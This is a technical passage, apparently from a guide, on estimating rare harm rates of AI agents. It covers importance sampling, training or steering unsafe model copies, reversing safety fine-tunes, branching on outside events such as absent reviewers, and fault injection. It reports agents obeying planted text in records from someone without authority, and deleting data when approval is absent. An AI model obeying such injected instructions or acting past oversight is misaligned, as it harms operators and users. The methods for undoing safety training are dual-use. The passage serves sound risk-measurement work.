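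The predictor is harder to transfer. Hwang and colleagues train it on trial runs of the unchanged agent to predict the reward each run goes on to collect. For a rare harm, the trial runs would probably contain no examples. The analyst could instead train the predictor on a more common precursor, such as any change to data outside the project folder. The grouping cannot bias the estimate, so a poorly chosen precursor would only waste runs, as long as the final count uses the real definition of harm.

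## Sample from a changed model and correct the result

Splitting leaves the agent's own probabilities unchanged, so it helps little when harm comes without warning. In importance sampling, the analyst runs a changed model that causes harm more often, then weights each harmful run to correct for how much more likely the change made it.

### The correction

Let P(run) be the probability that the original agent produces a run and Q(run) the probability that the changed one does. By definition,

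p = sum over runs of P(run) × harm(run)

where harm(run) is 1 or 0. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(run) changes nothing:

p = sum over runs of Q(run) × [P(run) / Q(run)] × harm(run)

The right-hand side is an average over runs of the changed model. The analyst can therefore draw N runs from that model and compute

estimate = (1 / N) × sum over sampled runs of [P(run) / Q(run)] × harm(run)

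A harmful run counts as its ratio P/Q instead of as one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes two tokens, a command and its target, and that only "delete all" is harmful.

| Token | Original model | Changed model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delete" | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| "all", after "delete" | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

In 100 samples from the changed model, about 20 are harmful. Each harmful sample has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 20 × 0.001 / 100, or 2 in 10,000, which is the original probability. The estimate has a relative error of 20%. Plain sampling would need 125,000 samples to match that error.

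The example works well because every harmful output has the same ratio. A formula from Yang and colleagues, slightly rearranged, gives the error when the ratios differ:

relative error² = (1 − r + spread) / (N × r)

Here r is the share of the changed model's runs that end in harm, and the spread is the variance of the ratios among those harmful runs, divided by the square of their average ratio. A good changed model causes harm often and raises the probability of every harmful run by about the same factor. A perfect one would cause harm every time and make every ratio equal p, so a single run would give the exact answer, but building it would require already knowing p.

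### Small differences over a long run

A run's probability is a product over its steps, so its ratio is one too:

P(run) / Q(run) = product over tokens of P(token | prefix) / Q(token | prefix)

This product covers only the tokens that the model writes, including any reasoning it writes before acting. A tool's reply also has a probability, but it cancels if both models work in the same environment, because it is then the same under P and Q.

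Suppose the changed model makes every token of a 1,000-token run 1% more likely. The run's ratio is then 1/1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 21,000. That isn't a problem if all harmful runs have a similar ratio. But if the changed model makes every token of another harmful run 1% less likely, that run's ratio is 1/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 23,000. One such run would count as much as nearly 500 million runs of the first kind, and the analyst would hardly ever sample it.

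Differences in random directions partly cancel. If each token's ratio is equally likely to be 1% above or below 1, the average squared ratio over 1,000 tokens is 1.0001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.1, so the analyst needs about 10% more harmful runs than if every ratio were 1. If each ratio is 10% above or below 1, the average squared ratio is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, and the analyst needs about 21,000 times as many harmful runs as if every ratio were 1. A typical run then has a ratio of about 1/150, and a few runs with enormous ratios keep the average at 1.

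One remedy is to change the model for only part of the output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues make unsafe versions of a model by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to its internal activations. The unsafe version can write the first tokens and the original model the rest, so every later factor in the product is exactly 1. With 500 samples, they estimated probabilities of harmful output of about 1 in 10,000, and their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to get matching estimates. But they need examples of the harmful behaviour to find the steering direction.

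### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues' Iterative Unalignment trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event. The method has three components and needs no harmful examples.

The copy has the original weights plus a small set of trainable ones. The same weights act at every token, so one adjustment shifts whole outputs in a coordinated way.

A signal guides the training. The event can't do this at first, because nearly every sampled output is harmless. If the event is that a certain word appears, the signal is the log-probability that the copy gives the word at each position, averaged over the output. This number can be computed for every output, whether or not the word appears. The signal can be broader than the event, since harmless outputs with a high signal only waste samples. But it should be high on every route to the event, because the training may neglect harmful outputs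 with a low signal.

A penalty keeps the ratios stable. At every token, it measures how far the copy's probabilities for all possible next tokens have moved from the original's. Each round of training improves

signal − strength × penalty

on a fresh batch of 128 outputs. After each batch, the program strengthens the penalty if the ratios vary more than a target allows and weakens it if they vary less. When Yang and colleagues fixed the strength too low, the copy collapsed onto a few easy outputs and the estimates were far too small. When they fixed it too high, harmful outputs stayed rare. After 300 rounds the program freezes the copy, draws new outputs and applies the ratios.

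Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events in two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million weights) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most of these events, a particular token appeared within 10 to 50 tokens after a prompt such as "Once upon a time". The rarest events had probabilities of about 1 in a billion. The true probabilities are easy to check, though the events have little to do with safety. At each position in an ordinary output, the model computes the probability that the token comes next, so even an output without the token helps estimate the event's probability. For the rarest GPT-2 event, about a million ordinary outputs gave a reference value with an error under 1%.

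The table shows how many samples are needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value, for GPT-2 outputs of ten tokens. The last column shows the reduction in computing time, counting the time spent on training.

| Event | Probability | Plain sampling | Iterative Unalignment | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in that order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
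| "a", "the", "king", in that order | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", in that order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |
| One rare token (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |

For single tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the average saving was above 800 at every plotted output length and accuracy. The strictest accuracy was to within a factor of about three. For common events, training the copy takes more computation than it saves.

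These gains are large, but the target, an estimate within a factor of ten, is loose. Plain sampling reaches it once it can expect about three harmful runs, whereas a 10% error takes about a hundred. With only 128 samples after training, the 95th-percentile error of the GPT-2 estimates averaged a factor of 15 for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. The drop in gains from single tokens to combinations also matters, because harm by an agent looks more like the combinations. Three tokens in any order can appear in many more ways than a single token can, and the copy has to keep all of them likely.

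### Markov chain sampling

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, by McAllister Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, describes a way to sample a changed distribution without training a changed model. A program starts with one complete output, cuts it at a random point and lets the original model rewrite the rest. It keeps the new version if its score is higher. If the score is lower, it keeps the new version only some of the time, and less often the further the score has fallen. Repeated many times, this produces outputs with probability proportional to

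P(output) × e^(bias × score)

When the analyst corrects for the change, P cancels from the ratio, leaving only the score and an unknown constant. The program runs chains at ten bias strengths, adds some ordinary samples, and solves for the constants together.

McAllister Dorman and colleagues estimated how often a children's-story model with 8 million weights would write 100-token continuations that are very hard to read. Using about 400 million tokens each, the chains reached outputs orders of magnitude rarer than any that plain sampling found, many of them one repeated syllable. McAllister Dorman and colleagues stress that the method needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders could use it through an ordinary API. But doubling the length of the chains changed some of the estimates for the rarest outputs by nearly as much as the estimates themselves, so they trust those only to the order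 of magnitude.

Yang and colleagues argue that rewriting the end of an existing output is a poor way to find harmful outputs unlike any the chain has already produced. They ran both methods on five single-token events, giving the chains 1.38 times as much computing time as the other method.

| True probability | Iterative Unalignment | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
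| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The chains did as well on the two more common events but never produced the other three. The comparison puts the chains at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues did not tune the biases and ran each chain for 1,219 steps at each bias, whereas McAllister Dorman and colleagues ran theirs for 40,000. Yang and colleagues' objection about verification is harder to answer, because the only check on the rarest estimates in the story experiment was plain sampling, which had found no such outputs.

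### Reversing a safety fine-tune

Developers often train a model further to suppress a fault and then want to know how rare the fault has become. The training itself supplies a way to bring the fault back. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, take the token probabilities of the model before and after such training and push them the opposite way:

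log P_α(token) = log P_before(token) + α × [log P_before(token) − log P_after(token)] + constant

The mixture is the trained model at α = −1 and the earlier model at α = 0, and larger values exaggerate the fault. Pernice and Aranguri had used a similar mixture with a less safe model in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They measured the failure rate at several mixture strengths, fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those rates, and extended it down to the model of interest.

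Reichherzer and colleagues need to measure the failure rate at only one value of α. They first scan many values and record how far the token probabilities have moved, which doesn't require judging any outputs. They use the shape of that curve to choose a value where failures should be frequent but the line should still be straight, and judge 1,024 outputs there. In one example, the model has to compare two secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison takes, and 124 of the 1,024 outputs at α = 4.5 did this unsafely.

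That batch yields two estimates. One uses importance sampling, with a ratio for each failure. The other extends the line of the log failure rate against α. The line's slope is the average rate at which the log-probability of the same failing outputs rises with α, and the program can calculate it from the token probabilities it already has.

In 37 of 41 test cases, the extended line gave a rate within a factor of three of a direct count, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. It was about five times too high in one case and eight times too low in another. The method assumes the line stays straight all the way down.

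### A missed route

Importance sampling doesn't assume a straight line, but its estimate includes only the harmful runs that the changed model produces. The two-token example could have a second harmful route, "reset all". The original model writes "reset" with probability 0.1% and follows it with "all" 30% of the time, so the true p is 2 + 3 = 5 in 10,000. The analyst, thinking only of deletion, has trained a changed model that writes "reset" just 0.01% of the time, so "reset all" has a probability of 3 in 100,000 and a ratio of 10.

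In 1,000 samples, there is a 97% chance that "reset all" never appears. The analyst then has about 200 harmful outputs with identical ratios and reports 2 in 10,000 with an estimated error of 6%, but the true value is 2.5 times as high. In the other 3% of cases, a single "reset all" adds 10/1,000, or 1 percentage point, which raises the estimate to about 20 times the true value. The average over many repetitions equals the true value, but a single estimate is either too low or far too high.

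Reichherzer and colleagues measured this failure. For one programming task, direct counting found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000. The amplified model's failures included none of those failing programs, so the importance-sampling estimate was 1.3% of the direct count, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2%. For another task, one rare failure in the batch made the estimate 11 times too high. In the seven cases where the amplified model reproduced at least 90% of the known failures, the estimates were between 0.8 and 1.4 times the direct count. An analyst can't calculate in advance what percentage of the known failures the amplified model will reproduce, because that requires the direct count.

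The ratios don't reveal poor coverage either. Yang and colleagues point out that the copy rarely writes the harmful outputs that would widen the spread, so a batch can look most stable when its coverage is worst.

Several precautions help:

- **Mix in the original model.** *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies importance sampling to test questions, draws some samples from the original distribution. If a tenth of the runs come from the original agent, no ratio can exceed 10, so no single run can distort the estimate beyond that. A rare route may still fail to appear.
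- **Use several changed models.** The analyst can train one for each known route, pool their runs and divide P by the average of their Qs. A failure that only one of them produces is evidence that the others miss things.
- **Compare two kinds of estimate.** For the task with 21 failures, the extended line was 1.3 times the direct count, so a gap of about 100 between the two estimates would have raised the alarm. In another case the estimates differed only by a factor of three, and both were far too low.

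None of these gives a firm upper limit on p, because only ordinary runs can put a limit on the probability of harm by routes nobody thought of. If M ordinary runs contain no harm by such a route, the total probability of harm by such routes is at most about 3/M. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs, as many as plain sampling needs to put the same limit on p.

### Agents with tools

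The methods need different kinds of access. All three sets of tests estimated probabilities for fixed prompts.

| Method | What the analyst needs | Longest outputs tested | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Unalignment | The weights, and a signal for the harm | 50 tokens | Gemma-2, 2.6 billion weights |
| Amplify, Locate, Estimate | Token probabilities of the model before and after fine-tuning | Short functions | Qwen3-8B |
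| Markov chains | Outputs, and a graded score for the harm | 100 tokens | 8 million weights |

Splitting, by contrast, samples only from the original model, and Liu and colleagues do no training. Someone with only API access to an agent is limited to splitting, Markov chains and plain sampling.

Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each single-token event with the prompt fixed, so each copy covers only one task. Training a copy of Gemma-2 took 45 minutes on one processor for outputs of ten tokens. At that rate, a thousand tasks would take about 750 hours, not counting the extra time for an agent's longer outputs.

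None of the tests involved an agent that calls tools. In principle the formula applies to an agent in a sandbox, because the replies cancel, but three difficulties remain.

The most obvious difficulty is the length of agent runs. Suppose the changed model's token probabilities differ from the original's in random directions, and these differences may increase the required number of harmful runs by at most a factor of ten. The differences can then average about 22% over 50 tokens but only 1.5% over 10,000, and a long agent run can easily contain 10,000 tokens. This limit would matter less if the two models differed at only a few tokens. An analyst who has already measured where the risk rises could change the model there and use the original everywhere else. For the agent that sometimes connects to a live database, the analyst would change the model only while it chooses the connection. None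 of these studies tried this on an agent.

The changed model also needs a training signal. Training cannot directly improve whether an agent deleted important data, because that is a yes-or-no fact about the environment. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step as the signal, such as the delete command itself. They tested this only with a copy trained to write one word, on events that also required other words, and the error grew as they added words. A signal based on the delete command would also miss the maintenance script that empties the tables, and missing a route like that leads to a confident underestimate.

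The analyst has deliberately made the changed agent more dangerous, and it has working tools, so the sandbox has to contain behaviour that the original agent would almost never show. The simulated services also have to respond realistically to that behaviour, because the correction adjusts for the change in the model's probabilities but not for mistakes in the simulation.

An analyst can test the procedure on an event common enough to count in ordinary runs. If the agent connects to the live database in 2% of runs, 10,000 ordinary runs will measure that rate with a relative standard error of about 7%, and the corrected estimate from the changed agent should agree with it. Agreement would support the ratios and the signal up to that point in the run, but it would not show whether the changed agent finds every way to do damage afterwards.

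## Branch on events outside the agent and sample inside each branch

Nobody can list all the commands an agent might issue, but some events outside the agent have only a few possible outcomes. A password is in a readable file or it isn't, the human reviewer is at work or away, and an outside service answers or fails. An analyst can build a small tree from such events, as a reactor analyst does with valves and pumps, and then run the unchanged agent many times under the conditions of each branch. This lets the analyst test the agent often in rare, dangerous conditions. Weighting each branch's results by its probability then corrects for how seldom those conditions occur.

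Nejad and colleagues also combine broad scenarios with detailed simulation in SIMPRA, but their scenarios can leave out some possibilities. The branches here must cover every possibility because their probabilities have to sum to one.

### Four branches and 4,000 runs

The estimate is the same weighted average as for groups of tasks, with branches in place of groups. If a branch has probability w, and k of its n runs end in harm, then

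estimate = sum over branches of w × k/n

If h is the true probability of harm in a branch, the branch probabilities are known and all runs are independent, the variance is

variance = sum over branches of w² × h(1 − h) / n

Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Because w is squared, an imprecise harm rate in a very improbable branch barely affects the estimate of p.

In this constructed example, a credential for a live database lies exposed in an agent's working folder in 2% of runs. The reviewer who normally approves risky commands is absent in 10% of runs, and the commands then go through without approval. The two events are independent, so the probability of both is 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002. The analyst does 1,000 runs in each of the four branches. The last two columns are per 100,000 runs of the agent in ordinary use.

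| Credential exposed | Reviewer absent | Branch probability | Harmful runs in 1,000 | Estimated harmful runs | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.882 | 0 | 0 | 264 |
| Yes | No | 0.018 | 4 | 7.2 | 16 |
| No | Yes | 0.098 | 2 | 19.6 | 62 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.002 | 150 | 30.0 | 34 |

The estimate of p is 5.68 × 10⁻⁴, or about 57 harmful runs in 100,000. Over half of that comes from the branch with both events, which would occur only about eight times in 4,000 ordinary runs. The variance formula gives a relative error of about 25%. With 4,000 ordinary runs, the relative error would be 66%, and an analyst would need about 27,000 ordinary runs to match the tree's relative error.

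That comparison makes the tree look better than it is, because the formula treats the first branch's harm rate as zero. A thousand runs without harm show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Since 88% of all runs fall in this branch, it could contribute up to about 2.6 × 10⁻³ to the overall harm rate, nearly five times the whole estimate.

To get an upper limit on p, the analyst can divide the 5% chance of error equally among the branches, compute a 98.75% limit for each, and add the weighted limits. The result is about 520 in 100,000, nine times the estimate. Ordinary sampling with two harmful runs in 4,000 would give a limit of about 157 in 100,000. Giving each branch the same number of runs improved the estimate but raised the upper limit, because the most common branch received only a quarter of the runs.

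The analyst also has to run the combined branch rather than work it out from the others. The exposed credential alone led to harm in 0.4% of runs and the absent reviewer alone in 0.2%, but together they led to harm in 15%. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) also found that hazards interact, in an experiment with a similar structure. It planted four everyday hazards in a simulated world of nine apps, one at a time and all together, and ran 16 models in each version. The hazards included a message from somebody with no authority over the task and a failed write that didn't reveal whether the change had gone through. The drops in pass rate from the four separate hazards added up to 67.3 percentage points, but all four together lowered it by 38.2, which suggests that they often cause failures on the same tasks. Yet 18.9% of the failures flagged in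 the combined version appeared in none of the matching runs with a single hazard. To turn such results into a value of p, an analyst would also need to know how often each hazard occurs in real use.

### Dividing the next runs

If the harm rates were known, the analyst could use the square-root rule for dividing runs among groups of tasks. In its exact form, known as Neyman allocation, the best division is

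n proportional to w × √(h(1 − h))

If runs cost more in some branches than in others, the analyst divides each branch's share by the square root of its cost per run.

An alternative is to give each branch runs in proportion to its probability. Jourdain and Etoré (2007) note in *Adaptive optimal allocation in stratified sampling methods* that this never gives a higher variance than plain sampling. But in the example it would lower the variance by only 8%, so nearly all the gain comes from extra runs in the rare, dangerous branches.

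The true harm rates are unknown, and using the observed rates in the formula would be a mistake. The first branch had no harmful runs, so the formula would give it no more runs and assign 70% of new runs to the branch where only the reviewer is absent. But if the first branch's true harm rate were 1 in 10,000, a pilot of 1,000 runs there would produce no harmful runs 90% of the time, even though the best division would give that branch 59% of the runs.

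*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) estimated an average error rate over five groups of examples whose own error rates ranged from 2% to 35%. Dividing the budget according to a small pilot gave a squared error between 4 and 38 times that of the best division, and the results worsened as the budget grew. Equal allocation gave about 1.4 to 1.5 times the squared error of the best division. The paper's method draws a plausible variance for each group at random, given the data so far, and sends the next sample to the group where it would help most. A group with few samples has a wide range of plausible variances, so it still has a chance of being sampled. This method's squared error stayed within about 15% of the best division's. Harm by agents is often much rarer than 2%, so pilots are even less reliable for estimating it.

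A simpler precaution is to add one imaginary harmful run and one imaginary harmless run to each branch before applying the formula. The imaginary runs affect how the next batch is divided but are left out of the estimate. In the example, the first branch would get 79% of the next batch. If the batch has 10,000 runs and the branch still has no harmful ones, its upper limit drops from 264 to 30 in 100,000. Morikawa and colleagues also advise setting a minimum number of samples per group, since a rule that optimises only the average may give too few samples to a group that matters for other reasons.

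In this example, if the first branch were perfectly safe, the best division of runs among the branches would need about one-fifteenth as many runs as plain sampling. If that branch had a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the best division would still need about a third as many. Branching on outside events saves many runs only if those events cause most of the harm.

### Using one run in several branches

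The reviewer's absence makes no difference until the agent asks for approval. If the agent never asks, the run is the same in both branches, so the analyst only has to do it once. Otherwise, the analyst can save the state at the first request and continue once with the reviewer and once without, much as a reactor simulation code splits a run when a valve has to open.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, tested a similar idea to predict an agent's harm rate after its operator added a gate that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try again. They couldn't tell from a log of 7,200 runs without the gate whether either of two gates was acceptable, because the log contained no refusals. They then reran only the runs that each gate would have interrupted, starting from saved states. The reruns led to the same decisions as a live test of both gates, and used half as many calls to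 the agent as a live test would need to reach those decisions.

The shortcut works only if the agent doesn't know in advance which branch it is in. When Zhao and colleagues announced the gate in the agent's prompt, predictions from the log no longer matched live runs. If the agent can find out at the start that the reviewer is away, perhaps from a shared calendar, the two branches need separate runs from the beginning.

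Errors in the saved state also affect the estimated harm rate. Zhao and colleagues show that if the probability of any outcome after a restart is off by at most γ, the overall harm rate is off by at most γ times the share of runs that continue from a saved state. If 5% of runs ask for approval and γ is 1%, the error is at most 0.05 percentage points, a quarter of the 0.2% harm rate in the branch where only the reviewer is absent.

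Runs shared between branches are not independent, so the variance formula above no longer applies. The analyst has to estimate the error from repeated passes, as with splitting.

### Events the agent can influence

An event belongs at the start of the tree only if its probability is the same whatever the agent does. For example, the tree can start by branching on whether a developer left a credential in a folder last month. But if the agent itself might print a credential into a public log, that event should be sampled along with the agent's other actions.

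Even when the event happened before the run, the agent may never come across it. In the study by Lia and Dipta, one hazard was planted text in a record, which asked the agent for an action unrelated to its task. When all the hazards were present, this text reached the agent in 56% of runs on average. Agents obeyed it in 10.2% of all runs and in 19.5% of the runs where they had read it. If the branch probability is the chance that such text exists, the matching harm rate is 10.2%. Using 19.5% would nearly double the estimate.

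Some events can happen only in response to the agent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how agents handle faulty tools, and two of its faults occurred only when the agent called a particular tool. One made the tool unavailable and the other renamed one of its parameters. Although the tools came from each task's reference solution, these faults occurred in only 71% and 74% of trials, respectively. The paper excluded the remaining trials from its analysis, which makes sense for studying how agents react to a fault, but an estimate of p has to include them. If an unavailable tool leads to harm in 10% of the runs that call it, 71% of runs call it, and the other runs cause no harm, the branch's harm rate is 7.1%.

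Omitting such runs can noticeably change a result. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the connection between agents and their tools. No fault occurred in 55 of 450 runs, and in 17 of those the agent had made no tool calls. The average task score was 60% lower than in fault-free baseline runs, and 67% lower when they excluded the 55 runs.

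Their study also helps decide where an event belongs in the tree. They distinguish permanent faults, which affect every later call, from transient ones, which affect a single call, and intermittent ones, which come and go. An outage that began before the run and lasts throughout can be a branch, but a transient or intermittent fault has to happen during the run, with some probability at each call.

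When each call has some probability of failing, longer runs meet more faults, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out about its own fault tests. If 1% of calls fail, a 10-call run has a 10% chance of at least one failure and a 60-call run has a 45% chance. An analyst who puts exactly one failure into every run and multiplies by the average chance gives short runs too much weight and long runs too little. If agents in trouble make more calls, the estimate of p will probably be too low.

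Faults that are rare per call would seldom occur in a test. The analyst can make them more frequent and correct each run with the same ratio as in importance sampling. Suppose that 0.1% of calls fail in real use and 5% fail in the test. A run with 20 calls and one failure then has a weight of

(0.001 / 0.05) × (0.999 / 0.95)¹⁹ ≈ 0.05

The agent's own probabilities are unchanged, so the analyst doesn't need access to the model, and both failure rates are known exactly. But the weights become uneven in long runs. A run with 60 calls and no failures would have a weight of about 20, so a longer run needs a smaller increase in the failure rate.

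### Branch probabilities that rest on judgment

An operator may be able to count how often a reviewer is absent but have little more than a guess at the chance that a credential is exposed. According to Jackson and colleagues, analyses of catastrophic AI risk usually leave this kind of uncertainty implicit in a narrative or a set of scenarios instead of modelling it with probabilities.

Failure records may not give the probability that a call fails. Iannillo and colleagues based their fault profile on 57,240 discussion threads from public software projects that connect agents to tools. Explicit error messages made up 71% of the faults in the profile, and permanent faults made up 91%. These are shares of reported failures, so they don't measure how often calls fail, and Iannillo and colleagues note that such reports over-represent failures that persist and are easy to reproduce. An analyst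 could use the shares to divide a "service fails" branch by type of failure, but would need the operator's own records for the probability of the branch itself.

The tree makes a doubtful probability easy to vary without new runs, because the harm rates stay the same. In the constructed example, if the credential is exposed with probability e, then

p = 0.0002 + 0.0184 × e

If e is between 0.5% and 5%, p is between 29 and 112 in 100,000. When e comes from a count, its error can be combined with the sampling error. For example, if the 2% comes from 10 exposures in 500 past runs, the standard error of e is 0.63 percentage points. This contributes about 11.5 in 100,000 to the standard error of p, compared with 14.5 from sampling. The combined standard error is 18.5 in 100,000, or a third of the estimate.

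Treating the two events as independent is also a judgment, and it can affect the estimate more than either probability does. Suppose credentials are exposed only during hurried work at night, when no reviewer is on duty. The overall probabilities would still be 2% and 10%, but the reviewer would be absent for every exposure. The branch with both events would have a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.002, and p would be 316 in 100,000, more than five times the original estimate. If the operator's records include dates and times, the analyst should count how often the events happen together instead of multiplying their probabilities.

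The list of outside events may also be incomplete. An analyst who thinks that 0.1% of runs happen under conditions no branch covers can keep that probability separate, as reactor analysts do with truncated probability. Those conditions could add anywhere from 0 to 100 harmful runs per 100,000.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds a related quantity, the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure that no earlier run has shown. For every candidate value of this chance, the paper's program keeps a score that rises after each run without a new kind of failure and drops after each run with one. It rules out a value once that value's score is high enough. The chance falls as more kinds of failure are found, so the program also starts a new score at every run and combines the scores. The bound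 is valid no matter when the analyst stops, and in a test on records of real coding agents it was tighter than simpler alternatives. It covers new failures only under the conditions that the runs sample. For example, if the network never goes down in the test environment, the runs won't show what the agent does during an outage.

### Choosing a method for each branch

Each branch can have its own method because, if the branch estimates are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of the branch's probability. Improbable branches rarely need an elaborate method. Showing that a branch contributes less than 1 harmful run in 100,000 takes 600 clean runs if its probability is 0.002, but about 265,000 if its probability is 0.882. At $6.60 a run, the 265,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million.

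For each branch, the analyst can go through these steps in order and stop at the first method that fits.

1. Work out the cost of plain sampling. Bounding a branch's contribution below a limit takes about 3 × w / limit clean runs, and measuring its harm rate to within 10% takes about 100 harmful runs. If that is affordable, nothing else is necessary.
2. If the agent makes only a few choices from a fixed menu, and the analyst can read the probability of each one, use a tree with a cutoff. The truncated probability should be well below the harm rate that the analyst needs to detect.
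3. If harm takes several steps, and each step is common enough to count, merge similar histories and estimate the steps separately. If continuations from the merged histories show that they are not alike, use the merged states only as groups for splitting.
4. If the analyst can save and restore runs, and some early sign of danger appears in ordinary runs, use splitting. An analyst with only API access can group the runs by facts about the environment.
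5. If harm comes without warning, and the analyst has the model's weights or token probabilities, consider importance sampling. It works best when the dangerous choice takes up a short stretch of text. Because the changed model may miss a route to harm, the analyst should first test it on a more common event.
6. If nothing fits, do as many ordinary runs as the budget allows and report the upper limit.

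In the constructed example, the branch with both events needs only plain sampling, because about 670 runs will produce 100 harmful ones. Only the first branch might justify saved states or a changed model.

### What a reviewer needs to check the result

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) asks assessors to keep a log for every estimate with their main assumptions, their reasoning, possible biases, the quality of the evidence, and how much the estimate would change if an important assumption did. For a tree with sampled branches, a reviewer also needs the following:

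- The exact model version, prompts, tools, sampling settings and mix of tasks. Zhao and colleagues add the way the model is served, because processing several requests together can change its outputs.
- The definition of harm, the program or judge that detects it, and the share of harmful runs that this judge catches.
- Each branch's events, probability, range and evidence, with a clear label on any number that is a judgment, and the reason for treating events as independent.
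- The number of runs in each branch, the number in which the event actually reached the agent, and the number that ended in harm. The list should include runs that the analyst discarded and the reason for discarding them.
- An upper limit for every branch without harmful runs, and the probability set aside for conditions that no branch covers.
- The method used in each branch, any weights, and the variation between independent repetitions.
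- The rule for dividing runs among branches and for deciding when to stop. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell whether the analyst stopped because the results looked good.

The logs should record when harm happened, as well as whether it did. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, leaving out the timing raised the upper limit on harm by as much as 2.5 times, because the harm could have come before or after the point where a gate would have stopped the run.

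They should also record what the agent could have learned after a fault. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same injected fault and the same outcome even though a later tool call revealed the error in only one of them. This record lets a reviewer tell whether an agent ignored a visible warning or never had one.
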